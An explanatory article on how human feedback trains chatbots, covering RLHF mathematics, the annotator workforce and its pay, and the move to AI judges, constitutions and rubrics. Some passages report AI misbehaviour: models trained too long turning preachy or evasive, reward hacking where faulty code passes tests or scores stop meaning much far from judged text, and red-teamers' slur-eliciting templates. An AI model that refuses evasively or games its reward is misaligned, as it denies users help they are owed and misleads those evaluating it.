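# Who supplies human feedback as AI automates the outsourced labor that provides it

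## What is human feedback, and where do workers enter the training of a model?

Human feedback is people's judgments of an AI model's output, which developers use to change the model. Most often, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Sometimes the person writes the answer the model should have given. This feedback partly shapes the tone of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and their tendency to refuse some requests. The companies that make these chatbots have relied heavily on paid workers to provide it. The industry calls these workers annotators, labelers or data workers.

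Much of this labor has come from countries where it costs less, including Kenya, India and the Philippines, according to Privacy International's explainer *Humans in the AI loop*. AI models now do some of the work, and AI companies hire more people with degrees and professional credentials for the rest. If the annotators change, the models trained on their judgments may change too. The size of that effect depends on which judgments are used in training and how.

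### One prompt, from annotator to chatbot

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised November 2026) gives an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a chatbot built on the same model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

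Human feedback enters during post-training, which turns a base model into one that follows instructions. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that annotators had written, using about 13,000 prompts. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with annotators comparing the model's answers.

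Suppose a user asks for an angry letter to a landlord who has kept a deposit. The model runs twice and produces two letters. Letter A is stern and sets a deadline. Letter B is much angrier, arguably closer to what the user wanted, and ends with a veiled threat. An annotator reads both, checks the guidelines and marks A as better. That mark is called a preference comparison, and it usually doesn't include the annotator's reasons.

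Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by having annotators rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. They gathered rankings on 33,000 prompts. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators also rated on a four-level scale how strongly they preferred the better answer, and could then edit that answer to improve it further.

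A verdict on two letters to a landlord is no direct help with a question about tax, so the developer trains a second model to generalize from the verdicts. This reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number in place of the next word. The number is a prediction of how highly annotators would rate the answer. To get from choices to numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

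P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that an annotator picks A over B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers to the same prompt. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and have no units. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. It converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward model gives letter A a score of 2 and letter B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

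Training penalizes the reward model for bad predictions. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and training corrects the scores by more. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the total penalty is low.

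The reward model's preference can depend on who the annotators are. If ten people judge the two letters and seven choose A, the gap that best fits their choices is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The gap would be the same whether all ten people wavered or a firm majority disagreed with a firm minority. If a different group of ten split three to seven, the gap would become −0.85 and the reward model would favor the threat. Whether real groups differ by that much is an empirical question. In practice, the developer seldom sees the split. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but had only one person judge most comparisons because of the cost.

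In the last stage the annotators drop out. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, 31,000 of them in InstructGPT's case. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximize, averaged over many answers, is

r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π(answer) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and π₀(answer) the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets the price. Developers need it because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what annotators judged. Far from there, a high score may mean very little.

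Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training on the judgments of about 40 contractors therefore made up for a hundredfold difference in size, at least in the opinion of people doing the same job.

Some developers skip the reward model, which doesn't change the annotator's task. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible language model under the objective above. For that model, the reward of an answer equals β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both letters answer the same prompt, so this term cancels in r(A) − r(B). This leaves a Bradley-Terry formula that contains only the language model's own probabilities, so the developer can train on the comparisons directly, making letter A more likely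 relative to letter B. Meta chose this method for Llama 3 after finding that it took less computing power than the usual reinforcement learning and worked better.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes current training methods that add reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, determines the reward. In the imitation stage, answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones, and AI judges now make some of the comparisons. But he says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

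### Four different jobs

People use "data labeling" for several kinds of work that have little in common except the workforce. Privacy International reports that in May 2024, 97 labelers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote an open letter to President Biden. The letter groups labeling images and text for ChatGPT with watching murders and beheadings, often for more than eight hours a day. That makes sense for a labor campaign, but it helps to separate these tasks when asking whose values a chatbot learns.

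Annotators influence a chatbot directly when they compare or write answers. The reward model learns to predict which answers they choose, and the language model learns to imitate the answers they write. If annotators as a group dislike blunt answers or forgive confident mistakes, the model's answers are likely to reflect that.

Annotators who label harmful text for a safety classifier can affect a chatbot whose answers they never see. They mark passages as hateful, sexual, violent or harmless, and a separate model learns to detect the difference. Developers can then use this classifier to remove text from a language model's training data, to block requests and replies once the product is running, or to measure progress. Ouyang and colleagues used an automatic toxicity scorer to evaluate InstructGPT's output. Filtering the training data changes the language model itself, while blocking does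 not. Filtering can also have unwanted side effects. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which efforts to reduce toxicity made models worse at handling text from under-represented groups.

Content moderation on a social platform is further removed from model training. Moderators decide whether posts stay up, and those decisions probably have some influence on models. A platform can reuse the decisions as training examples for classifiers, and a post taken down before a crawler reaches it cannot end up in a training set. Both effects are indirect and hard to trace in any particular model.

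Labeling images and other raw data teaches a language model little about values such as honesty or avoiding harm. Annotators typically mark which figures in a street scene are pedestrians and which are cyclists, so that a driving system can tell them apart. The work takes judgment and is sometimes frustrating. Annotators have had to decide, for example, whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as an item of clothing.

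The effect of a lost contract on a chatbot therefore depends on what the workers did. Closing an office where people drew boxes around cars is serious for those workers but has almost no effect on a chatbot's values. A much smaller change among the people who compare answers could affect those values more.

### Who hires the annotators, and who writes their instructions

One or more companies usually operate between the AI developer and the annotator. In the longest version of this chain, a developer buys from a data vendor such as Scale AI or Surge AI, and the vendor finds workers through an online platform or an outsourcing firm. Platforms such as Outlier and Remotasks, both part of Scale AI, sign people up as independent contractors and pay by the task. Outsourcing firms employ their workers and often put them in an office. The best-known is Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco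 and its annotators in Nairobi. The chain is often shorter. For example, Meta dealt with Sama directly, and OpenAI found some of InstructGPT's annotators on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

The supply chains can also be longer. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. It cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research center, of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labeling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon also lets its cloud customers hire annotators as an add-on, through vendors it recommends.

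The instructions for annotators mostly come from the company developing the model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote them, revised them during the project and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. When a company buys the data through a vendor, Lambert writes, the two agree on a long document of priorities and corner cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

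Companies further down the outsourcing chain seem to discipline workers more than they add criteria for the work. A former Sama worker told Arends that she did all her work for Meta on Meta's own software, and that Sama handled only the time tracking. Platforms set qualifying courses, which are often long and unpaid, and workers have complained that the courses give conflicting instructions. Many annotators do not know whom they are working for. Privacy International cites Kenyans on Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned it, and whose projects had code names such as "Crab Generation". When the written guidelines don't cover a case, workers in that position can hardly guess what the developer would want.

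Developers' instructions vary a lot in how much they leave to the annotator's judgment. OpenAI's researchers screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator who could reasonably have picked the threatening letter to the landlord under the first rule should have picked the stern one under the second.

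By contrast, Anthropic mostly left its annotators to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, though it told them that "lying isn't helpful" (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). It assessed the most prolific annotators on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, but did not measure whether they agreed about harm. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) interprets the contrast as a difference in the annotators' role: OpenAI used them to extend its researchers' judgment to cases the researchers had no time for, while Anthropic treated their judgments as evidence in their own right. If that is correct, replacing the annotators should matter less under OpenAI's design than under Anthropic's, provided the new ones follow the guidelines equally well.

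That is a large proviso. Coyne points out that even OpenAI's instructions did not make clear whose standard of harm an annotator should apply, and Lambert lists whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values as an open question. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its human preference data in full together with the methods it used to collect them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, but does not publish how it translates that document into what annotators read.

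## Who has supplied the feedback so far?

National statistics seldom count annotators, and the companies that hire them seldom disclose how many they hire. The usual starting point is the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), which estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. That range covers anyone who finds and completes paid tasks through a website or an app, including translators and web designers as well as people who tag photographs.

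The lower figure is based on registered accounts. About 60% of platforms gave their number of registered workers, and the Bank's team predicted the rest from web traffic. It divided the total by 1.83 because the average worker has accounts on nearly two platforms. Many people sign up out of curiosity and never do a task, so the number working is much smaller. The team put it at 52 million in one passage and 60 million in another, and cites an earlier study that found only 14 million.

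The higher figure comes from a survey of internet users in 17 low- and middle-income countries, including Kenya, India and the Philippines. People who mistyped a web address or visited a dead site saw a questionnaire instead of an error page, and 7,015 of them completed it. The survey counted anyone who had done even one online task in the previous 12 months as a gig worker. The team used the answers to estimate the number of gig workers in each country, then used traffic to gig platforms to estimate the number in each region. For example, it estimated that Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had 17.5 million gig workers combined. Those three countries produce about 81% of sub-Saharan Africa's traffic to the platforms, so the team estimated 21.7 million for the whole region.

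Much of the gap between 154 million and 435 million comes from China, where outsiders have trouble measuring web traffic. Without China, the survey figure falls to 283 million. The survey also counted many people who do very little gig work. Only 132.5 million qualified as main workers by hours and share of income, and the rest did gigs on the side. The Bank's team checked some of its results against labor-force data from Vietnam, which it also applied to the Philippines. Its estimate of main workers in the Philippines was 6% lower than the one from labor-force data, but when it included everyone else, its figures were more than four times too high by the same comparison. The 435 million is best read as a ceiling, as the Bank presents it.

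Annotators make up an unknown fraction of these gig workers. The only relevant figure in the Bank's review is a 2013 market estimate, in which microwork (very small tasks, such as tagging an image) brought in $0.1 billion of the $2 billion that clients spent on the whole sector. That estimate is old and measures spending rather than the number of workers. The gig figures also miss part of the annotation workforce. A salaried worker in an outsourcing firm's office in Nairobi doesn't find tasks on a platform, so they shouldn't appear in either count.

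Some smaller figures for Kenya do concern annotators. The Data Labelers Association, a workers' group in Nairobi, had 800 members in October 2025 according to AFP (2025), and 1,100 by June 2026 according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). Its vice president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told WageIndicator that it had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. When Meta ended its contract with Sama, more than 1,000 people lost their jobs at once. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that nearly everyone its reporter met in Nairobi had done data work or knew someone who had, but the reporter was at a conference on AI and journalism, where such people are more likely to be found. Together, this evidence suggests a Kenyan workforce in the tens of thousands, perhaps more. That is far fewer than the millions implied by the World Bank's survey, which was not meant to count annotators.

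The Bank reported its survey results mainly by region, so it doesn't give comparable figures for India or the Philippines. East Asia and the Pacific had 51% of online gig workers, followed by South Asia. Better counts would have to come from employers, but contracts often bind outsourcing firms to secrecy. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025), said people he interviews at big companies sometimes don't know how many workers their companies have.

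### Age, education and pay

The WageIndicator Foundation, which collects data on pay, and the Data Labelers Association surveyed Kenyan data workers in 2026. The 57 respondents were about 27 years old on average, roughly half were women, and most had a bachelor's degree. This fits how the association's president, Kinyua (2026), describes her members in *Human Capital*. She describes a country full of young people with university degrees, good English and decent internet access, but few other jobs.

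In the month before the survey, the men earned an average of 26,107 Kenyan shillings (about $200) from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and the women earned 21,850 (about $170). Yet 94% of the women and only 72% of the men made at least the minimum wage for similar work, which doesn't legally apply to these workers. Both results can be true because only the minimum-wage comparison adjusts for hours, and some of the men worked very long hours, up to 229 paid hours in a month.

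The minimum wage is also a low standard. WageIndicator calculates a "Living Tariff", the amount a self-employed person needs to cover ordinary living costs plus the internet, power and insurance that an employer would otherwise pay for. Two in ten of the men and none of the women earned that much. The women also worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. Unpaid work in this trade includes training, paperwork and looking for the next task.

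With fewer than 30 people of each sex, the difference between 94% and 72% amounts to about six respondents. The sample also wasn't random. According to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*, the association reached workers through its own channels, so people who already followed a labor campaign were probably more likely to answer. They answered while the layoffs at Sama were at their peak, which must have raised the share who were worried about their future (nine in ten) but should matter much less for age and education. The timing could have pushed reported earnings up or down, since some people may have been describing an unusually bad month while others who had already lost their work may not have responded. The results also don't separate people who judge chatbot answers from people who tag photographs.

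Evidence from the Philippines, India and Latin America is patchier. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2025 article by Silva on the news site Equal Times, covers people in the Philippines who labeled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI. They described pay below the legal minimum and no health insurance or paid leave. For India, much of the demographic research concerns Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that opened in 2005 and now advertises more than 500,000 contractors. Studies reviewed in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) found that its Indian workers were mostly men, while its American workers were more evenly split between men and women.

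The sex ratio in such studies depends heavily on where the researcher recruits. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America, of whom 68.8% were women. (That isn't a whole number out of 30, so not everyone can have answered the question.) Almost all the annotators Mushro recruited through Mechanical Turk and the survey company Qualtrics were men, so the women must have come mostly from the WhatsApp and Signal groups she also used. Half of the annotators said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71% had two or more jobs. Mushro, who is affiliated with a data vendor, also reports that buyers prefer the Spanish of Spain, and that recordings of it can pay more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America.

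American annotators earn far more, though their pay can also be poor by local standards. Silva recounts that US workers who trained Google's model through the outsourcing firm Appen got $10 an hour until they organized and won a raise to $14.50. At the higher rate, they would earn the Kenyan men's average monthly pay in about 14 hours. Rents are lower in Nairobi than in American cities, but not by enough to explain the gap. Differences in skill or output don't explain it either. Fairwork, a research project based partly at Oxford, surveyed crowdworkers (people who pick up tasks on platforms like Mechanical Turk) around the world and found substantially worse conditions in poorer countries, even when workers there did the same tasks for the same client at least as well.

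### The annotators behind two early assistants

Very few of these people can have influenced how a chatbot answers. The published records that identify whose judgments trained a model cover small groups. The two most detailed date from 2022 and describe models that have since been replaced several times.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. The published percentages for nationality fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Those who didn't answer may have differed, but Ouyang and colleagues describe the whole group as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

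Ten of the 19 gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. That probably includes some of the Bangladeshis, since the published list of options doesn't include South Asian. Fourteen were under 35, and 17 had a university degree, seven of them a master's. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that OpenAI had paid them fairly.

OpenAI screened candidates partly on how well they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded those answers from 1 to 7. Finally, OpenAI asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about. It wanted a team that could recognize offense against many groups, but it couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates to assess themselves.

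A test like this could easily select people who think like the researchers. It doesn't seem to have made the group unusually uniform, though the evidence is limited. OpenAI also hired some annotators from the same two sources without testing them, to check the finished model. They agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the people who had passed. The screening could still have shifted the average opinion.

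Anthropic collected its 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness mainly from US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master" qualification, and added some people from Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, describes the whole group as US-based. Anthropic had tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce and found the quality of its data considerably lower, but it based that judgment on spot checks and says it made no systematic study.

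Early in the project, Anthropic found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. It started with the best writers among them and built a regular team of about 30, roughly half from each site. In a typical week, the workers from Mechanical Turk made at least 80% of the team's comparisons. They were paid by the task, which rewarded speed.

These annotators often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. When the researchers later judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

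A wider group did the red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to produce something harmful and then mark which of its two replies is worse. Anthropic used those choices to train a model that scores harmlessness. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 324 US-based crowdworkers took part, but about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. Workers on Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, earning at least $15. Those on Upwork received $20 an hour. Some workers found ways to go faster, such as reusing a template that asked for an insulting word, beginning with a given letter, for some group, and changing only the letter and the group.

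The people who answered these surveys compare as follows.

| Source | Annotators | Answers | Age | Women | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WageIndicator | Kenyan data workers, 2026 | 57 | about 27 on average | about half | most |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT contractors, 2022 | 19 of about 40 | 74% under 35 | 44% | 89% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness paper | Anthropic's regular US team, 2022 | 28 of about 30 | 46% under 35 | 46% | 71% |
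| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | US red-teamers, 2022 | 115 of 324 | 25% under 35 | 52% | 64% |

Most people in every group had been to university. About a third of American adults have a degree, according to the census figures Anthropic used for comparison, so even its red-teamers had degrees at nearly twice the national rate. The groups differ more in age, and they also differ in ethnicity. Anthropic's regular team was 68% white and its red-teamers were 82% white, compared with 32% of the InstructGPT contractors who answered. Only one member of Anthropic's regular team was Black.

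### What developers disclose now

Anthropic's 2022 papers gave the number of annotators, where they came from, how Anthropic chose them and roughly what they earned. Its reports on later models contain much less about annotators. *Decoding Alignment* quotes the 2024 report on Claude 3, in which Anthropic attributes the work to "several data work platforms" without naming them. The tasks include choosing preferred outputs, rating outputs against a range of criteria and testing for safety weaknesses. The 2025 report on Claude 4 has a similar statement, so people were still making preference comparisons for Claude that year, but the statement doesn't give how many there were or which countries they lived in.

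Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, so her organization, SOMO, pieced the supply chain together from press reports, union statements and the companies' own publications. It linked Amazon to 18 vendors, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. Of the 30 vendors on its list, 20 are headquartered in the United States, but many of them recruit worldwide, so a vendor's headquarters doesn't indicate where its annotators are.

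Companies have commercial reasons to keep this quiet, because a vendor that supplies an AI company's training data learns a good deal about what the company is trying to build. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google quickly said it would stop using Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, experts told the news site Rest of World that secrecy also lets technology companies distance themselves, legally and ethically, from the workers.

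Neither reason explains why a company couldn't publish a table of its annotators' nationalities and ages, as OpenAI did in 2022, since such a table doesn't have to name any vendors. Researchers already think papers should report such details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) audits language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025, checking whether each reports the annotators' gender, nationality, training and pay, among other things. Even a full table would leave out how and why the company chose these people. Coyne found that technical reports often give only part of the reasoning behind such choices, or none.

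### Do chatbots get their values from Kenya, India and the Philippines?

The records only partly support the common claim that the feedback came from workers in the Philippines, India and Kenya. The evidence is strongest for the Philippines. Filipinos were among the largest groups in OpenAI's survey, level with Bangladeshis, who are rarely mentioned in this discussion. The survey included one Indian and no Kenyans. Anthropic's data from the same year contained no judgments from any of the three countries, because the company had decided not to use workers abroad.

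Some of the better-documented work on later chatbots also took place in rich countries. The Appen workers who won the raise to $14.50 were in the United States and were training the model that Google now calls Gemini. Other Americans worked on Gemini in 2025 for the contractor GlobalLogic. In Dublin, staff of the outsourcing firm Covalen provide services to Meta that include AI training. Silva describes these jobs only briefly, so it isn't certain that all of them involved comparing answers, but they are at least as close to that work as any jobs on record for Nairobi.

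Kenyan workers have mostly described different work in public. Kanyugi, who has labeled images since 2018, told AFP that annotators have to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them so that a model can learn from the pictures. Meta used Sama for content moderation as well as AI training. In OpenAI's best-known Kenyan project, also through Sama, workers labeled harmful text for a safety classifier for less than $2 an hour. Apart perhaps from some of the training work for Meta, none of this involved comparing or writing a chatbot's answers.

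The belief probably comes largely from which workers have spoken up. Kenyan moderators and labelers have sued, organized and talked to reporters, often at some risk to their jobs. The 20 or so Americans who produced most of Anthropic's early comparisons have received no such attention, so a reader of the news would reasonably conclude that the Kenyan workers trained the chatbots.

Still, Kenyans and Indians have probably had some part in it. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan annotator with eight years' experience, has worked on prompting the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, according to WageIndicator. Several of the Latin Americans in Mushro's survey worked for Outlier and Remotasks, whose owner, Scale AI, supplied some of the InstructGPT contractors. A good deal of the preference data since 2022 has probably come through such platforms from low-wage countries, though nobody outside the companies can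 say how much. The companies have also begun to hire more people for their credentials, which may have changed the mix of workers again.

Even where annotators' nationalities are known, they are weak evidence about the values in the feedback. OpenAI's instructions and screening left its Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors limited room for their own views. Anthropic's annotators had more room, but so few of them did most of the work that the habits of one or two prolific people could matter more than anything the annotators shared as Americans.

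OpenAI's survey also counted people rather than the judgments each person made. If the four Filipinos worked full time and the three Americans worked an hour a week, the reward model would have learned mostly from the Filipinos, but the table of nationalities would be the same. Testing the belief properly for a current model would require knowing what share of comparisons came from each country, which a vendor could probably work out from its payment records.

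## How does AI take over the giving of feedback?

AI models now make many of the judgments used in post-training, which a vendor's payment records would not cover. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has become a default method in published research, according to Lambert. The methods differ in how much work they leave to people. In some, an annotator still looks at every item, while in others a few researchers write about a page of principles and a model applies them hundreds of thousands of times.

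### Labels that a person only corrects

The mildest change is automatic pre-labeling. A model draws a box around a cyclist or marks a comment as hateful, and an annotator accepts the label or fixes it. Annotators no longer label from scratch, but they still have to look at every item. Suppose that checking a label takes a third as long as making one. If the model is right nine times out of ten, 100 hours of labeling shrink to about 43, with 33 spent checking everything and 10 spent redoing the mistakes. If the model is right two times out of three, the job still takes about 67 hours.

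In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the guidelines that human experts had followed in finance, law and biomedicine. In early 2025, four standard chat models matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. On one of the two legal datasets, all four got fewer than half the labels right. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they would probably do at least this well now.

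Some of the errors come from guidelines written for people. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on marking disease names in medical abstracts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its marks that were correct with the share of disease names it found (1 is perfect), was 0.36 with a brief task description and 0.46 with the human annotators' guidelines. The score rose to 0.50 when a model revised the guidelines based on the errors, and to 0.58 when a human expert did. GPT-4o often skipped "tumor", for example, which the project's medical vocabulary classes as a disease. Human annotators learn such conventions in training sessions, but a model needs them in writing, so part of the annotators' work becomes editing guidelines.

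Developers can also take people off the items that models find easy. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions and measured how much they disagreed about each one:

D = −Σ p · log₂(p) / log₂(6)

Here p is the share of the six models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. D is 0 if all the models choose the same label, 1 if each chooses a different one, and about 0.39 if they split evenly between two. Experts then labeled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed and gave their reasons, which a model used to rewrite the guidelines. With the new guidelines, the models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with guidelines that two experts had refined in weekly meetings over six months. The extra expert work took a few hours. The method misses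 mistakes shared by all six models, because they produce no disagreement and so no expert sees them.

### AI judges that compare answers

For chatbots, the larger change is that models make preference comparisons. The judge can be an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a prompt that contained instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and ended with words such as "Preferred Response=". They then took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. If these were 0.54 and 0.36, the first response would score 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. Because models tend to favor a response for its position, they had the judge compare each pair in both orders and used the average score as the label.

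The reward model then learns from the 0.6 label, whereas a human comparison would usually record only which response the person preferred. The label resembles a 60–40 split among annotators, but it reflects one model's uncertainty, and people might split quite differently.

Lee and colleagues, at Google, trained small models in two ways. One set learned from human comparisons in existing OpenAI and Anthropic datasets, the other from an AI judge's verdicts on the same pairs. People then evaluated the results:

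| Test | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, which readers tend to like, and adjusting for length lowered the scores from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. The judge was also much larger than the models it trained, which may have helped. With a judge the same size as the trained model, the score on summaries was still 68%.

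Reward models trained on AI feedback predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human feedback, at 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful replies. Yet people liked the final models equally well, which is harder to explain. An AI judge's agreement with annotators on single pairs is therefore an imperfect guide to how good the resulting model will be. Lee and colleagues also dropped the reward model and had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, which worked at least as well.

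The three human datasets contained more than 170,000 comparisons. The AI version needed none of them as training labels, though the researchers used a few thousand per task to find the best prompt for the AI judge. People's main remaining job was the final test, in which three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers.

### Principles in place of annotators

An AI judge needs a standard to apply. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) at Anthropic. It replaced human judgments about harm with those of an AI applying 16 written principles, called a constitution.

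In the first stage, Anthropic's researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it, and the new version advised against hacking and mentioned the legal risk. The model repeated this critique and revision four times for each prompt, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers then trained a base model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

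In the second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model chose between two possible replies to a conversation according to one of the principles, such as to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Anthropic trained a single reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the comparisons. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

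Crowdworkers compared replies from different models and judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgments of harm. The test was not quite fair to the human side, because Anthropic told the crowdworkers to choose the reply that engaged with the question when two replies were equally harmless. The annotators who produced the older training data had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion, so the model trained on their judgments was marked down for evasive replies.

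Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became preachy or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the constitution's principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Researchers can make this kind of correction by editing a sentence in the constitution and running the labeling again, whereas with human annotators Anthropic would have had to collect new comparisons.

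The remaining human work is to write the principles, read samples for odd habits like these, and test the result. Bai and colleagues collected about 18,400 human comparisons to test 24 versions of their models, but chose the 16 principles in a way they call ad hoc. Anthropic's current document is longer and more deliberately written. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors and three other people, then "several Claude models, and many other contributors". Five named people is not far from the 20 or so crowdworkers who produced most of Anthropic's early comparisons. The bigger change is that the standard is now a public text written largely within the company, though Anthropic has also experimented with principles written by outside groups.

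### Automatic checks and rubrics

Developers can often grade answers to mathematics and coding problems without a human judge or a reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual verifiable reward as 1 if the model's answer matches the known correct answer, or if its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Someone still has to write or collect the problems, supply correct answers or tests, and make sure the tests are sound, because a faulty program that passes them earns the full reward. Developers can then reuse each problem to grade any number of attempts.

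A right answer can also come from bad reasoning, and an automatic check of the answer gives it full marks. For many requests, such as the angry letter to a landlord, there is no correct answer to check at all. Rubrics can help with both. An expert or a model lists criteria for a good answer and gives each a weight, and an AI judge decides which ones an answer meets. In the simplest version, described in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

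score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose the rubric for the landlord letter gives 3 points for stating the facts, 2 for setting a deadline, 2 for sounding angry and 3 for making no threat. Letter A states the facts, sets a deadline and makes no threat, but it is stern rather than angry, so it scores 8 out of 10. Letter B states the facts and sounds angry, but it sets no deadline and ends with a veiled threat, so it scores 5. If anger were worth 6 points and the absence of a threat only 1, A would score 6 out of 12 and B would score 9. The choice between letters, which annotators used to make directly, now depends heavily on the weights the rubric's author sets.

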